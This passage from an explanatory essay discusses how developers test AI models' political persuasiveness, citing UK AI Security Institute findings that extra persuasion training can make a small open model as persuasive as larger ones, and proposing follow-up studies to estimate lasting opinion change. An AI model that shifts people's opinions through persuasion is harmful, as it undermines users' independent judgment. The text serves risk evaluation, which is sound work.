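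Governments' own tests have similar limits. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, says in *How do AI models persuade?* that the real-world effect remains uncertain because people may not choose to have long political conversations with an AI. It also found that extra training on successful persuasion could make a small open model as persuasive as much larger ones. A developer's test before release therefore does not cover more persuasive versions that others may train later.

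A short test can still support several conclusions. A large immediate effect justifies precautions, because a persuaded person can transfer money within minutes. If earlier models took the same test, developers can see whether a new one is clearly more persuasive. A precise result close to zero makes a large lasting effect of one conversation unlikely, since effects seldom grow after a single exposure. However, a short test does not measure what happens when people talk with a model every day, although Google's definition of the threshold refers to change "over the course of interactions".

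Developers could fill part of this gap without delaying releases by following up with people who had talked with an earlier model, so that its six-month results were ready when the next model arrived. If the earlier model had moved opinions by 10 points at first and 1.5 points after six months, and the new one moved them by 12 at first, the best guess for its effect after six months would be 1.8 points. The true figure would be far higher if the new model's effect faded half as much as expected, so developers would still need to follow up with its participants after release. Google already commits to monitoring models after release and revising its risk assessments when it learns something new, so it could include these later results in its revisions.
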